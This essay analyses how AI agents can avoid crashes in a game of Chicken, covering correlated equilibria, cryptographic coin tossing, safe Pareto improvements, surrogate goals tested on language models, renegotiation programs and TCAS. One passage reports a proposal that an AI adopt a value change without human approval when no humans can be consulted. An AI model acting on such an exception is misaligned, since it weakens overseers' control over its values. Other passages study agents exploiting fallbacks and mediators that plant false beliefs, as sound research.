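| 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 5.25 | 4.67 |
| 10 | 6/7 | 1/14 | 5.79 | 5.69 |
| 100 | 51/52 | 1/104 | 5.97 | 5.96 |
| 1,000 | 501/502 | 1/1,004 | 5.997 | 5.996 |

*Limits on the Power of Cryptographic Cheap Talk*, by Hubáček, Nielsen and Rosen, uses the same payoff table with *L* = 0 and also gives 5.25 as the best equal payoff. When the crash is severe, the expected payoff with the deck is barely higher than in the mixed equilibrium, but the crash never happens.

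The best deck leaves no margin for doubt, because an agent that receives Swerve expects the same payoff whether it obeys or dares. With *L* = 0, it thinks the other will swerve with probability 2/3 and expects 14/3 either way. In general, it thinks the other will dare with probability 1/(3 + *L*), as in the mixed equilibrium. A sensible designer would use fewer "both swerve" cards. With *L* = 100, a deck with 90% "both swerve" cards gives each agent an expected payoff of 5.85, only 0.12 less than the best deck. An agent that receives Swerve then expects 5.79 from obeying and 1.37 from daring.

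Some correlated equilibria are unsafe. With *L* = 0, a deck that produces a crash one time in five and each one-sided outcome two times in five is a correlated equilibrium, but it gives each agent an expected payoff of only 3.6. An agent that receives Dare from this deck expects 14/3 whether or not it obeys, so it has no reason to disobey. Agents should check what is in the deck before they agree to use it.

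### Who draws the lot

A mediator must be honest, and if its recommendations are private, it must also keep each agent's recommendation secret from the other. The cluster's operator might favour a larger customer, or let one agent see both recommendations. If an agent told to swerve learns that the other was also told to swerve, it will dare instead.

With a public source of randomness, such as the last digit of a lottery draw, agents don't have to trust anyone with a secret. Everyone sees the whole result, so it can replace the public coin but not the private deck. The agents must also agree beforehand which number to use and what it means. Puelma Touzel (2026) illustrates this with a traffic light in *The fitness landscape of social norms in social dilemmas*. Agents need a norm to interpret the light, and the paper defines a norm as a prescription for one's own behaviour together with a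 description of the other's. Stopping on red makes sense only if a driver believes that the other will go on green.

Agents might also reach a correlated equilibrium without any outside signal. *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes outcomes a mediator can bring about from those agents reach by learning over many rounds. Garrido-Merchán warns that learning through self-play often leads only to a weaker kind of correlated equilibrium, in which a player does at least as well by following its signals as by always taking any one fixed action. The two kinds are the same in Chicken because each agent has only two actions. But either kind can include crashes, and the agents may also crash while learning.

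### Tossing a coin without a third party

The agents can also toss the coin themselves, even if they distrust each other. Blum (1981), in *Coin Flipping by Telephone*, imagined a divorced couple in different cities deciding who gets the car. Neither would accept a toss that only the other could see. Applied to Chicken, Blum's method works as follows:

1. Column multiplies two large secret primes of a suitable type and sends row the product, *n*.
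2. Row picks a secret number *x* at random and sends column the remainder when *x*² is divided by *n*.
3. Several numbers have the same squared remainder. They come in two kinds, equally common, and column guesses which kind *x* is.
4. Row reveals *x*, and column checks it. If column guessed correctly, column dares. Otherwise row dares.

The remainder commits row to one kind of number without revealing which. Suppose *n* is 21 and row picks 2, so it sends 4. The number 5 has the same squared remainder, since 25 is 21 + 4, but it is of the other kind. Row could cheat by revealing 5 instead of 2 whenever that made column's guess wrong. But anyone who knows both numbers can factor *n*. In this example, their difference, 3, is a prime factor of *n*. Finding the second number is therefore as hard as factoring *n*, which Blum assumed was impractical for 160 digits. Computers can now factor numbers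 of that length, so a modern version would need a longer *n*.

### The loser who hangs up

Row learns the result as soon as column guesses, and can refuse to reveal *x* if it has lost. Column could also receive *x*, see that it has lost, and claim that *x* never arrived. Blum proposed that both sides sign their messages so that a judge could force them to finish, but a court would be too slow to settle a booking at midnight.

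If column responds to a refusal by tossing its own coin, row can get a second chance by refusing whenever it loses the first toss, and so wins three-quarters of the time. Cleve (1986), in *Limits on the Security of Coin Flips*, proved that no two-party protocol removes this advantage completely if the party that remains must still produce a result.

Cleve's argument considers what each party would conclude if the other quit at a given moment. These fallback results are independent before the parties exchange any messages, but must agree by the end. The agreement has to develop over the rounds of the protocol, so at some round a party can gain by looking at its own fallback result and quitting if it dislikes it. With *r* rounds and full agreement at the end, a party can cheat to shift the probability of an outcome by at least 1/(8*r* + 2), so keeping the bias to one percentage point takes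 at least 13 rounds. Moran, Naor and Segev, in *An Optimally Fair Coin Toss*, later constructed a protocol whose bias is only about twice Cleve's minimum.

This limit has little effect in Chicken, where one percentage point of bias moves only 0.05 of expected payoff from one agent to the other and doesn't cause a crash. The agents can also use a deliberately unfair fallback, under which whoever quits must swerve. A loser then gets 2 whether it finishes or quits. The threat is credible because the punishment is itself a Nash equilibrium. *Sequential Rationality in Cryptographic Protocols* (Gradwohl, Livne and Rosen, 2010) uses punishments of this kind to avoid empty threats.

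But both agents must agree on who quit. Suppose row wins and sends *x*, but the message gets lost. Both then dare, row because it won and column because it thinks row quit. Row could wait for a receipt and swerve if none came, but column could then withhold the receipt and dare. A reliable channel, or a witness to what each agent sent, may therefore matter more than extra rounds of cryptography.

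### Dealing private cards

Private recommendations are harder to produce without a mediator, because each agent must learn only its own recommendation. *Achieving Irrational Correlated Equilibria without Mediator* (Wang, 2025) reviews earlier results showing that two players who can only talk to each other are limited to mixtures of Nash equilibria. They can therefore reproduce the public coin, which is such a mixture, but not the deck with a payoff of 5.25.

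In 2000, Dodis, Halevi and Rabin, in *A Cryptographic Solution to a Game Theoretic Problem*, showed that two players can replace the mediator if their computing power is limited. With the four-card deck for *L* = 0, their method looks roughly like this:

1. Row shuffles the cards, encrypts the two halves of each card separately, and sends them all to column.
2. Column picks a card. It disguises the encryption of row's half, so that row can't tell which card it was, and adds a secret number to its own half.
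3. Row decrypts both halves. It can read its own recommendation, but column's half is meaningless without the secret number. Row sends that half back.
4. Column subtracts the secret number and reads its recommendation.

Each agent also proves that it followed the steps, without revealing its secrets. Dodis and colleagues show that the agents can match the payoffs of any correlated equilibrium this way, assuming secure two-party protocols exist. Neither agent can gain more than a negligible amount by deviating, unless it has enough computing power to break the encryption.

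Row still learns its recommendation first and might quit if it dislikes what it sees. In the protocol by Dodis and colleagues, the other player punishes a quitter by holding it to the lowest payoff possible. Hubáček and colleagues object that in some games this also hurts the punisher, so the threat may be empty. They prove that a protocol can avoid empty threats exactly when no recommendation leaves a player expecting less than it would get in its worst Nash equilibrium. In some games with four or more actions per player, the best correlated equilibria fail this test. Chicken passes, because an agent that receives Swerve expects 14/3, more than the 2 it would get in its worst Nash equilibrium.

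An agent can also undermine the draw by revealing its recommendation. Suppose agents told to play Dare can prove it and always do. An agent that stays silent must then have been told to play Swerve. If both agents were told to play Swerve, each can work out that the other was too, and each is tempted to dare. The protocol should therefore give agents no way to prove their recommendations to each other.

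### When an agent misreads the coin

The following example is the author's own. Suppose that the agents use a fair public coin with *L* = 100, but each independently misreads it 1% of the time. Consider an agent that reads the coin as telling it to dare. If the other agent obeys what it reads, it will swerve if both read the coin correctly or both misread it:

0.99² + 0.01² = 0.9802.

Daring is worthwhile only if the other agent swerves with probability at least 102/103, or about 0.990. At 0.980, an agent expects 4.88 by daring and 5.92 by swerving, so it no longer gains by obeying a signal to dare. If both agents obeyed their signals anyway, they would crash about once in 101 meetings.

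The agents can still use the coin in equilibrium, but an agent that reads Dare obeys only about 49% of the time. They then crash about once in 420 meetings, compared with once in 10,609 in the mixed equilibrium. Full obedience is worthwhile again only if each agent misreads the coin less than about 0.49% of the time, or about 0.05% with *L* = 1,000.

Errors that an agent can detect are much less dangerous. Suppose the operator signs each result, and an agent that can't verify the signature swerves. If a damaged message never passes the check, the agents can't both receive Dare, so they never crash. Swerving is also the best choice for an agent without a valid message, because the other agent will dare almost half the time. Designers should therefore aim to make wrong signals detectable, so that agents can treat them as missing.

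### Whether people follow the signal

An agent that doubts the other will obey the signal faces the same calculation as one that doubts the other has seen it. Laboratory experiments give some idea of how often people obey. Duffy and Feltovich had 192 participants, mostly students, play Chicken against changing opponents for 40 rounds, with recommendations in half of them. Each player got 7 if both swerved and nothing if neither did. If only one swerved, that player got 3 and the other got 9. Everyone knew the probability of each recommendation and that following them was optional.

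| Recommendations | Followed | Crashes | Average payoff | Payoff if everyone obeyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 15.9% | 5.39 | – |
| Fair coin between the one-sided outcomes | 67% | 11.3% | 5.65 | 6.00 |
| Three equally likely cards | 73% | 14.0% | 5.44 | 6.33 |
| One-sided outcomes, with a crash 20% of the time | 54% | 19.2% | 5.18 | 4.80 |
| Both swerve 80% of the time (not an equilibrium) | 60% | 16.9% | 5.35 | 6.80 |

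The coin reduced crashes by less than a third, and average payoffs did not differ statistically significantly between the types of recommendation. People didn't follow advice blindly. Recommendations that were not an equilibrium had no significant effect on outcomes, even though everyone would have earned the most if all had followed them.

Duffy and Feltovich also describe an earlier experiment by Cason and Sharma (2007), in which people followed about 80% of recommendations in another version of Chicken. They obeyed more often when they played against a computer program that always followed its recommendations, even when another person received the program's earnings. Doubt that the other player would obey therefore seems a better explanation for disobedience than concern for fairness.

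Bone, Drouvelis and colleagues (2024), in *Following Recommendations from Public and Private Correlation Devices*, chose payoffs so that a public coin and a three-card private draw would each pay 14 if everyone obeyed. Their 96 participants followed the coin 78% of the time and the private recommendations 72% of the time, which was not a statistically significant difference. But they followed recommendations to swerve significantly more often when these came from the coin (88%) than from the private draw (75%). A player who ignored the coin's recommendation to swerve could expect a crash.

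When the shared signal recommended daring, players swerved instead 31% of the time in Bone and colleagues' experiment and 43% of the time in Duffy and Feltovich's. Yet daring was the better choice in both experiments, because enough opponents obeyed the recommendation to swerve. Swerving when told to dare is usually harmless, since both players swerve if the opponent obeys.

The more serious problem for AI agents is the 12% of cases in which people who should have swerved dared instead. With *L* = 100, an agent that receives Dare should obey only if the other swerves at least 99% of the time. A crash in these experiments cost people a few dollars at most, so they might obey more reliably when the stakes are higher, and language models may behave differently from people. The experiments do show that obeying a signal can be an equilibrium in theory even when people don't obey it reliably enough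 to justify daring if a crash would be severe.

### Signals with undisclosed odds

All of this assumes that the agents know how likely each signal is. *Coordination Mechanisms with Partially Specified Probabilities* (Giordano, 2026) studies a mediator that discloses only some facts about how it chooses. In the paper's Chicken example, the mediator always tells both players to swerve, but discloses only that it never tells both to dare. Players with no other information treat the three remaining possibilities as equally likely. They think they are facing the three-card deck, so they obey, and both swerve every time.

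In the payoff table used here, this would give each agent 6, more than any correlated equilibrium can give both. But it depends on the agents holding a false belief, so it is fragile among agents that can inspect programs or share information. An agent that saw the mediator's code, or a record of its past recommendations, would realise that the other agent always swerves and would dare.

The same technique can also do harm. Giordano proves that such a mediator, given enough freedom to design the messages, can bring about, at least approximately, any mix of action pairs that each occur in some correlated equilibrium. Every action pair in Chicken occurs in the mixed equilibrium, so the mediator could make a crash certain or nearly certain. Agents should be wary of following a mediator that won't publish its odds.

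### Why an agent that expects to win would agree

The agents must first accept the lottery and then obey its result. An agent that expects its opponent to give way may see no reason to risk the payoff of 7 it could get by daring.

The strength of this objection depends on the lottery. Suppose an agent thinks that, without one, the other would swerve with probability *q*. Its expected payoff would be 2 + 4*q* from swerving or 7*q* − *L*(1 − *q*) from daring. The public coin gives it an expected 4.5, so it would refuse the coin whenever *q* is above 5/8, because swerving would then give it more, however bad the crash is.

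Agents have much less reason to refuse the best private deck. An agent does better without it only if *q* is above (3 + *L*)/(4 + *L*), which is 3/4 when *L* = 0 and 103/104 when *L* = 100. All but the most confident agents therefore have a reason to accept the deck when a crash would be severe. This is the best argument for the extra work of making recommendations private, since the deck's advantage over the mixed equilibrium is tiny when a crash is that severe.

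Very confident agents and agents that have already committed remain a problem. If row has visibly locked in Dare, column should swerve however the coin lands. The lottery must therefore bind the agents, or at least take place, before either can commit to Dare. An agent might also accept only a lottery weighted in its favour. Every weighting of the public coin is safe, so the agents would have to bargain over the weighting, and each would again be tempted to hold out.

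Asking agents to accept the lottery before the draw helps, because neither yet knows whether it will win. But they may still disagree about how the game would go without a lottery. If each is certain that the other would give way, each will want an expected payoff of at least 7, and no lottery can give both that much.

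## The view that agents should improve every outcome and leave the choice of equilibrium open

A *safe Pareto improvement* (SPI) is a change to a game that leaves every player at least as well off however the original game would have been played. Two agents can therefore accept an SPI even if they disagree about how the original game would go. An agent that expects to win the original game can expect to win the new one too, and if both expect to win and both are wrong, the resulting conflict harms them less.

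An SPI is "safe" in the sense that it guarantees no agent loses by adopting it, but the agents may still crash. The word has a different meaning in "safe equilibrium".

### Why agents dispute what counts as an improvement

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a binding agreement to cooperate is clearly an improvement, because both players would otherwise defect. Chicken has no obvious default outcome. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) describes a friend who can either let Alice and Bob play Chicken or give them $5 each. The better choice depends on which equilibrium Alice and Bob would reach, and the paper calls equilibrium selection "an unsolved and probably unsolvable problem".

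Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, describe three problems that can block a deal when its terms depend on what would have happened without it. The agents may have no idea how the game would go, or they may have firm but conflicting expectations. They may also lie, since an agent that claims it was going to dare anyway can ask for better terms. A safe Pareto improvement (SPI) avoids all three problems because the agents don't have to say what would have happened.

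### Surrogate goals

The idea began as a way to make threats less harmful. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed it in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann coined the term "surrogate goals" in a 2017 blog post. A surrogate goal is an extra goal that people give an agent to draw threats away from what they actually care about.

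*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Bob, whose AI agent makes some of his business decisions. Alice threatens to spend $100 on negative advertising about Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Bob tells his agent to care just as much about Alice burning $100 of her own money as about the advertising. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead, which would cost her the same and is just as likely to work. If the agent refuses and she carries out this threat, Bob's business is unharmed.

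Alice has to believe that the agent treats the two threats alike. Even then, she has no reason to prefer the harmless one. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests giving her a small incentive by having the agent give in to a surrogate threat as often as it would to an ordinary threat that was slightly harder to carry out.

In 2022, Oesterheld and the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer developed this into a general theory of SPIs. In their model, players hand a game over to representatives and can tell them to play it with different payoffs or fewer actions. The theory compares games using two assumptions:

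- Players never use a strictly dominated action, meaning one that is worse than some other action whatever the opponent does. Removing it does not change how they play.
- Players play two games alike if the games have the same structure. This means that one becomes the other when you rename the actions and rescale each player's payoffs, by multiplying them by a positive number and adding a constant.

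Rescaling a game's payoffs does not change the players' best replies or the equilibria. If the rescaled game is at least as good for both players in every outcome, and better in some, they can switch to it without predicting how they would play either version.

### Chicken with Concede

Sauerberg and Oesterheld introduced *token games* in an earlier paper, *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025). Each player chooses a symbol, for example by writing it down privately before all the players reveal theirs together. The symbols do nothing by themselves, but the players have already committed to what they will do in the real game for each combination of symbols.

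Their 2026 example is a version of Chicken in which the column player has a third action, Concede:

| | Dare | Swerve | Concede |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Dare** | −9, −9 | 5, 1 | 8, 0 |
| **Swerve** | 1, 5 | 3, 3 | 8, 0 |

Column gets 0 by conceding and at least 1 by swerving if row swerves or dares, except that daring against a darer is worse still. Swerve therefore strictly dominates Concede, and column would never concede in ordinary play. Yet conceding produces a total payoff of 8, while the other outcomes without a crash produce only 6. If the players can make binding payments to each other, they can share this extra 2:

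| Row's token, column's token | Original payoffs | What the players commit to do | New payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dare, Swerve | 5, 1 | Column concedes and row pays it 3 | 5, 3 |
| Swerve, Dare | 1, 5 | Column concedes and row pays it 5 | 3, 5 |
| Swerve, Swerve | 3, 3 | Column concedes and row pays it 4 | 4, 4 |
| Dare, Dare | −9, −9 | They crash with probability 5/12 and otherwise both swerve | −2, −2 |

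In the last row, each player expects (5/12) × (−9) + (7/12) × 3 = −2. Every original payoff *v* has become 0.5*v* + 2.5, so the token game has the same structure as the original without Concede. No player gets less in any cell, and a payoff of 5 stays at 5. An agent that is certain it will dare successfully is therefore indifferent between the two games, and an agent with any doubt strictly prefers the token game. This means two agents that each expect to win can both agree to play it.

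Crashing on purpose after both players choose the Dare token preserves the original game's incentives, though it may seem perverse. If they swerved instead, each would get 3, which is as much as a player gets by choosing Swerve against Dare. Choosing Dare would then never be worse than choosing Swerve, so the players' incentives would change.

The commitments also cannot raise the payoff from a clash above −2. A successful darer must keep its 5, and the total cannot exceed 8, so the player that swerves gets at most 3. The gap between a player's payoffs of 5 and 1 can therefore shrink from 4 to no less than 2. Rescaling shrinks all gaps in the same proportion, so the clash payoff of −9, which was 10 below the swerver's 1, must end up at least 5 below the swerver's new maximum of 3.

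In the mixed equilibrium of either game, each player dares with probability 1/6. The token game reduces the probability of a real crash from 1/36 (2.8%) to 5/432 (1.2%). If both players are determined to dare, the token game reduces that probability from 100% to 42%.

This depends on the players treating the tokens as they would the real actions. That assumption is reasonable for agents that care only about expected payoffs, but less certain for language models, whose choices can depend on the names and order of the options. Designers would need to test it.

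### Why ordinary Chicken has no such improvement

The token game works because Concede offers a gain that the players would otherwise waste. In the Chicken table used here, the three outcomes (6, 6), (7, 2) and (2, 7) are already *Pareto optimal*, which means that even a lottery cannot give one player more without giving the other less.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove a theorem about two-player token games in which players can also burn utility, meaning that they commit to destroy some of their own payoff. After removing dominated actions, an improvement with the same structure exists only in two cases:

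- None of the remaining outcomes is Pareto optimal.
- Exactly one pair of payoffs is Pareto optimal, it gives some player its highest remaining payoff, and that player also has a different payoff somewhere else.

An SPI cannot improve any outcome of ordinary Chicken. Three of the game's payoff pairs are Pareto-optimal, and an SPI must leave them unchanged because raising one player's payoff would lower the other's. Row's payoffs of 7 and 2 must stay the same, so if the rescaling takes a payoff *v* to *mv* + *b*, then 7*m* + *b* = 7 and 2*m* + *b* = 2, which gives *m* = 1 and *b* = 0. The crash payoff therefore stays the same too, whether it is 0 or −100. Burning utility does not help, because it can't make a Pareto-optimal outcome better.

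Payments relax the condition, because only the outcomes with the highest total payoff have to stay fixed. In the paper's Asymmetric Chicken, there is no Concede action and row gets 6 instead of 5 when it dares alone. That outcome has the highest total payoff, 7, and gives row its best payoff. A token game can then move row's other payoffs a fifth of the way towards 6 without changing column's payoffs. For example, row's crash payoff rises from −9 to −6.

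In the Chicken table used here, payments alone achieve nothing. Mutual swerving has the highest total payoff, so each agent's 6 must stay fixed. With the 6 fixed, multiplying an agent's payoffs by less than 1 would lower the 7, and multiplying them by more than 1 would lower the 2.

### Selling the risk to an outsider

Ordinary Chicken does have an SPI if someone outside the game will bet on it. Applied to the table used here, the scheme of Sauerberg and Oesterheld works as follows. The agents commit to both swerve in the real game, whichever tokens they choose. They also commit to make payments that leave each with the payoff its token outcome would have given in the original game. Mutual swerving produces a total of 12, so there may be money left over. It goes to the holder of a security, which the agents sell before they choose their tokens:

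| Tokens | Original total payoff | Security pays |
|---|---|---|
| Both swerve | 12 | 0 |
| One dares | 9 | 3 |
| Both dare | −2*L* | 12 + 2*L* |

The agents split the sale price equally. Each gets its original payoff plus half the price, so both gain if the price is above zero. A buyer should be willing to pay something unless it is certain that both agents will swerve. If the buyer expects the mixed equilibrium with *L* = 0, it values the security at 8/3. Selling at that price raises each agent's expected payoff from 4.67 to 6.

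The agents never crash in the real game, because a clash of tokens costs them money instead. An agent that expects to get 7 would refuse a simpler agreement to swerve, but with tokens it keeps the 7 and also gets half the sale price.

The weakness is the size of the payments. With *L* = 100, two agents that both choose Dare must each pay 106. Sauerberg and Oesterheld assume that players have no budget limits, but an agent that could not pay would have less reason to avoid a clash. The sale must also not affect how the agents play, so they make no other commitments beforehand, the buyer has no influence over them, and they do not learn the price until afterward. If nobody will price the security, two pairs of agents in separate games can swap securities instead.

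### How often improvements exist

Sauerberg and Oesterheld looked for SPIs in 350,000 random two-player games with three to nine actions per player and payoffs between 0 and 1. To measure the gain in total payoff, they assumed that all outcomes left after removing dominated actions were equally likely.

| Method | Games with an SPI | Mean gain in total payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Representatives with altered payoffs (the 2022 method) | 6.4% | 0.042 |
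| Agreeing on one outcome at least as good as all the others | 7.5% | 0.044 |
| Token game | 9.0% | 0.046 |
| Token game with burning | 10.6% | 0.049 |
| Token game with payments | 46.3% | 0.151 |

The figure for payments is less impressive than it looks, because in 33% of all games every SPI they allow benefits just one player. Both players can gain in only 13% of games, and in nearly two-thirds of those they prefer different SPIs. With the 2022 method, the players' favourite SPIs differ in only about 3% of the games where an SPI exists. Payments thus increase the possible gains but also make the players more likely to disagree about which SPI to choose.

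The experiment leaves out games with two actions per player, such as Chicken, because removing a dominated action from such a game leaves a single outcome. Random payoffs are probably a poor guide to how often SPIs exist in real disputes, but they do allow a fair comparison of the methods.

### Renegotiation programs

Agents that can read each other's programs have another option. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, study *renegotiation programs*, which contain an ordinary program as a default and a proposal for what to do if the defaults lead to a bad outcome:

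```
if the other program also renegotiates:
    work out what the two defaults would do
    if both programs propose the same improvement:
        carry it out
    else:
        do what the default would do
else:
    run the default against the other program
```

In their example, two AI assistants must agree on one of three meeting slots. The first slot gives their employers payoffs of 3 and 1, the second gives them 1 and 3, and the third gives them 1 each. If the assistants choose different slots, there is no meeting and both employers get 0. Each assistant may insist on its employer's favourite slot because it expects the other to yield. If both can renegotiate and both propose the third slot as a fallback, each employer gets 1 instead of 0.

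An agent that adds a proposal to its program keeps its default if the other program proposes something different or does not renegotiate. If the proposals match, the agent does at least as well as before. Adding a proposal therefore cannot make it worse off, provided that no opponent treats it worse for being willing to renegotiate. DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that agents are certain this condition holds, and that they choose to renegotiate when indifferent.

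But agents might propose different improvements, which would recreate the original problem. Oesterheld and Conitzer called this the SPI selection problem. DiGiovanni and colleagues offer a partial solution in which each program announces a set of acceptable outcomes, which can depend on the other program. A rule then picks an outcome that is in both sets. The agents must use the same rule, but they have no reason to disagree about it, because they can get the same results under any rule by changing their sets.

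Under a similar assumption about punishment, DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that each agent is willing to accept enough outcomes to guarantee both agents a minimum payoff. An agent's minimum is its lowest payoff in any Pareto-optimal outcome. In Chicken it is 2, the payoff for giving way completely. Two agents whose defaults both dare would then get at least 2 each instead of −*L*. With *L* = 100, they could use a lottery that crashes 2.4% of the time and otherwise picks one of the two pure equilibria at random. DiGiovanni and colleagues also show that agents do not always have a reason to accept improvements beyond this minimum.

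### Whether protection encourages daring

A guaranteed fallback can change how agents bargain. Suppose an agent knows that its opponent will renegotiate any crash to a payoff of 2 each. If the opponent dares, the agent gets 2 whether it swerves or dares. If the opponent swerves, the agent gets 6 by swerving and 7 by daring, so daring is never worse than swerving. Without the fallback and with *L* = 100, the agent would dare only if it thought the opponent was at least 99% likely to swerve.

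If both agents reason this way, they get 2 each, compared with 5.96 in the mixed equilibrium. An agent that sets its default to Dare because it expects protection may also crash into an opponent that doesn't renegotiate. The Center on Long-Term Risk compares the problem to moral hazard, the tendency of people with insurance to take more risks.

Token games give agents no new reason to raise their demands, because they keep the relative payoffs of all outcomes the same. For the same reason, they cannot improve ordinary Chicken without outside money. Renegotiation can improve it, but only by making a clash less bad relative to the other outcomes. Advocates therefore need another way to stop agents from raising their demands.

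The Center answers that an agent should renegotiate only with opponents whose demands do not depend on the agent's willingness to renegotiate. This condition has two versions. *Participation independence* requires an opponent to demand what it would have demanded if the agent had not taken part in the SPI. *Foreknowledge independence* requires it to demand what it would have demanded if it had known beforehand that the agent would not take part. An opponent that demands 60% of a resource from everyone, but would have demanded only 50% if it had expected no SPI, meets the first condition and fails the second.

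Researchers have not settled which condition is necessary. The Center also acknowledges a flaw in the renegotiation algorithm that uses sets. The algorithm offers the fallback to any opponent using the same kind of program, so an opponent has little to lose by bargaining harder. Making the offer conditional looks like a simple fix, but the Center has not yet formally confirmed that it works.

Surrogate goals might deal with the problem more directly. An agent that truly cares about the surrogate has something to lose if a threat against it succeeds, so it has no reason to make reckless demands. But this works only if the agent adopts the goal before it decides on its demands. If it sets its demands first, it can ask for too much, knowing that a surrogate goal will later protect what it cares about.

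### What the improvement is measured against

Oesterheld has raised another objection, known as the justification gap. An SPI in the 2022 theory is better than having the representatives play the original game, but not necessarily better than every other instruction the players could give. In Chicken with Concede, for example, the players gain by replacing the original game with the token game, but this does not show that row should join at once instead of first committing to reject any token game that doesn't favour it more.

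Oesterheld discusses a reply in which agents adopt the surrogate goal first and leave all other commitments until later. The renegotiation approach is meant to close the gap by improving on any program an agent might choose, not just on one default. It works only if the assumptions about punishment hold. An agent might break them by using a crude rule, such as bargaining harder against anyone that uses SPIs at all.

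### Whether advanced AI would do this unaided

If SPIs benefit everyone, sufficiently capable agents might discover and adopt them without help. The Center on Long-Term Risk considers this likely, but not overwhelmingly so. Early AI systems, or the people who oversee them, might make commitments that rule SPIs out before anyone has thought carefully about them.

The Center gives the example of developers who forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war between AI systems killed all humans, the surviving AI could never adopt a surrogate goal, because no one could approve the change. The Center suggests allowing surrogate goals when the AI cannot consult any humans. It thinks this would add very little risk, although the AI would have to judge whether the exception applied, which is the kind of judgment the rule was meant to stop it from making.

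Its 2026 research agenda has three parts. The first is to test whether current models recommend commitments that would rule out SPIs, fail to suggest SPIs when they would clearly help, or reason incorrectly about them. The second is to work out when agents would choose to join an SPI, and then to persuade AI companies to keep that option open where doing so takes little effort. The third is to prepare for AI systems to do some of the research themselves.

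The agenda gives no failure rates for any model, but it reports anecdotally that current models are mostly poor at conceptual reasoning about SPIs, even when given substantial context, though they help with some tasks. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Evals for "SPI-incompatible" behavior and reasoning*, describes a workflow for the tests and roughly what should count as an unambiguous failure.

### Giving a language model a surrogate goal

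There is more evidence on whether designers can build a surrogate goal into a model. Oesterheld and colleagues wrote 101 scenarios with the help of GPT-4. Each had an ordinary threat, an equally costly threat to burn money, and a pointless threat, such as one to spend the money baking pineapple pizzas. A successful method would make the model give in to the money-burning threat exactly as often as it originally gave in to the ordinary one, without making it give in to pointless threats more often.

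Simply explaining the surrogate goal in a prompt worked poorly. Training the model further on examples (fine-tuning) worked best, and a method with three separate prompts came a close second. In the first step, the model judged whether the scenario contained a surrogate threat. If it did, the model translated that threat into the equivalent ordinary threat. The model then responded to the translation, using a prompt that did not mention surrogate goals.

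The three-step method had fewer side effects. The researchers also tested 1,216 situations in which money might burn but nobody made a threat, to see whether the methods had changed how the models responded to burning money in general. The probability that a model would act to save the money changed by roughly 1–5% with the three-step method and about 9% with fine-tuning.

The models, which included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, are now very old. Some initially refused to give in to any threat, while others gave in to pointless threats as often as to real ones, so the researchers had to adjust the prompts before testing. The scenarios also allowed only two responses, giving in or refusing. If an agent could instead counter Alice's advertisements with its own, it is unclear what the equivalent response to burning money would be.

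## The view that designers should fix rules of priority in advance

Advocates of priority rules think designers should decide in advance who dares, rather than leave it to the agents. The designers would set a rule that determines which agent has priority in any conflict. In the cluster example, the company that registered first might have priority on even dates and the other company on odd dates.

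Both agents must know the rule before a conflict arises, and it must depend on a fact that both can observe. The rule is then self-enforcing, like the bourgeois rule, because each agent does best to follow it if the other does. Populations of agents can develop such rules without a designer, but they may crash many times while learning. Alternating priority by date gives each company an average payoff of 4.5, the same as a public coin flip, and nobody has to send a signal on the night.

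With *L* = 100, the agent with priority should still dare only if it is at least 99% sure the other will yield, so a rule that most agents follow most of the time is not good enough.

### How airliners avoid each other

Aviation has a rule that comes close to this standard. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) is an on-board computer that works independently of air traffic control and directs pilots to climb or descend if a collision threatens. *Introduction to TCAS II*, published by the US aviation regulator, the FAA, traces the idea to a 1956 collision between two airliners over the Grand Canyon. Engineers first tried systems that needed no cooperation from the other aircraft. These proved impractical, partly because the two aircraft must make complementary manoeuvres. If both climb, they may still collide.

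TCAS works as follows:

1. It queries the transponders of nearby aircraft, which are radios that reply automatically. It estimates the time to the closest approach by dividing the distance by the closing speed.
2. Above 20,000 feet, it warns the pilots when this time falls below 48 seconds, and directs them to climb or descend at 35 seconds.
3. Before choosing a direction, it checks whether the other aircraft has already sent its choice. If so, it normally picks the opposite. If not, it chooses from the two aircraft's positions and speeds.
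4. It sends its own choice once a second, as a restriction on the other aircraft. An aircraft that has chosen to climb thus limits the other to descending.

Usually one aircraft detects the threat slightly earlier and the other adapts. Occasionally both choose at the same moment and their messages cross, like the letters in Schelling's example. If both have chosen the same direction, the aircraft with the higher Mode S address, a fixed number that identifies its transponder, reverses its choice. The address is unrelated to the aircraft's size or the urgency of its flight, but both systems know both addresses and apply the same rule to them.

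The address also determines which aircraft may change the plan later. Since TCAS version 7.0, the aircraft with the lower address can reverse its direction once if the situation changes, and the other must then reverse too. FAA safety studies found that TCAS would cause a few near-collisions itself, but would cut the total by more than 90%.

The aircraft have an easier problem than agents in Chicken, because neither pilot much minds who climbs and who descends. TCAS is good evidence that a fixed identifier can break a tie between identical systems, but it provides little evidence about whether an agent would accept a rule that gave it a payoff of 2 and its opponent 7.

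### Two sources of instructions

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing 757 cargo plane approached each other at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. Both carried TCAS. The FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200* reconstructs the last minute:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS warns both crews of nearby traffic |
| 21:34:49 | The air traffic controller in Zurich tells the Tupolev to descend |
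| 21:34:56 | TCAS directs the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats the instruction to the Tupolev |
| 21:35:10 | TCAS directs the Boeing to descend faster |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS directs the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

The Boeing's crew followed TCAS and the Tupolev's crew followed the controller, so both planes descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board. The Tupolev's copilot had pointed out that the TCAS instruction was to climb, but the commander replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller was working alone at two screens, with the main telephone system switched off for maintenance, and didn't know what instructions TCAS had issued.

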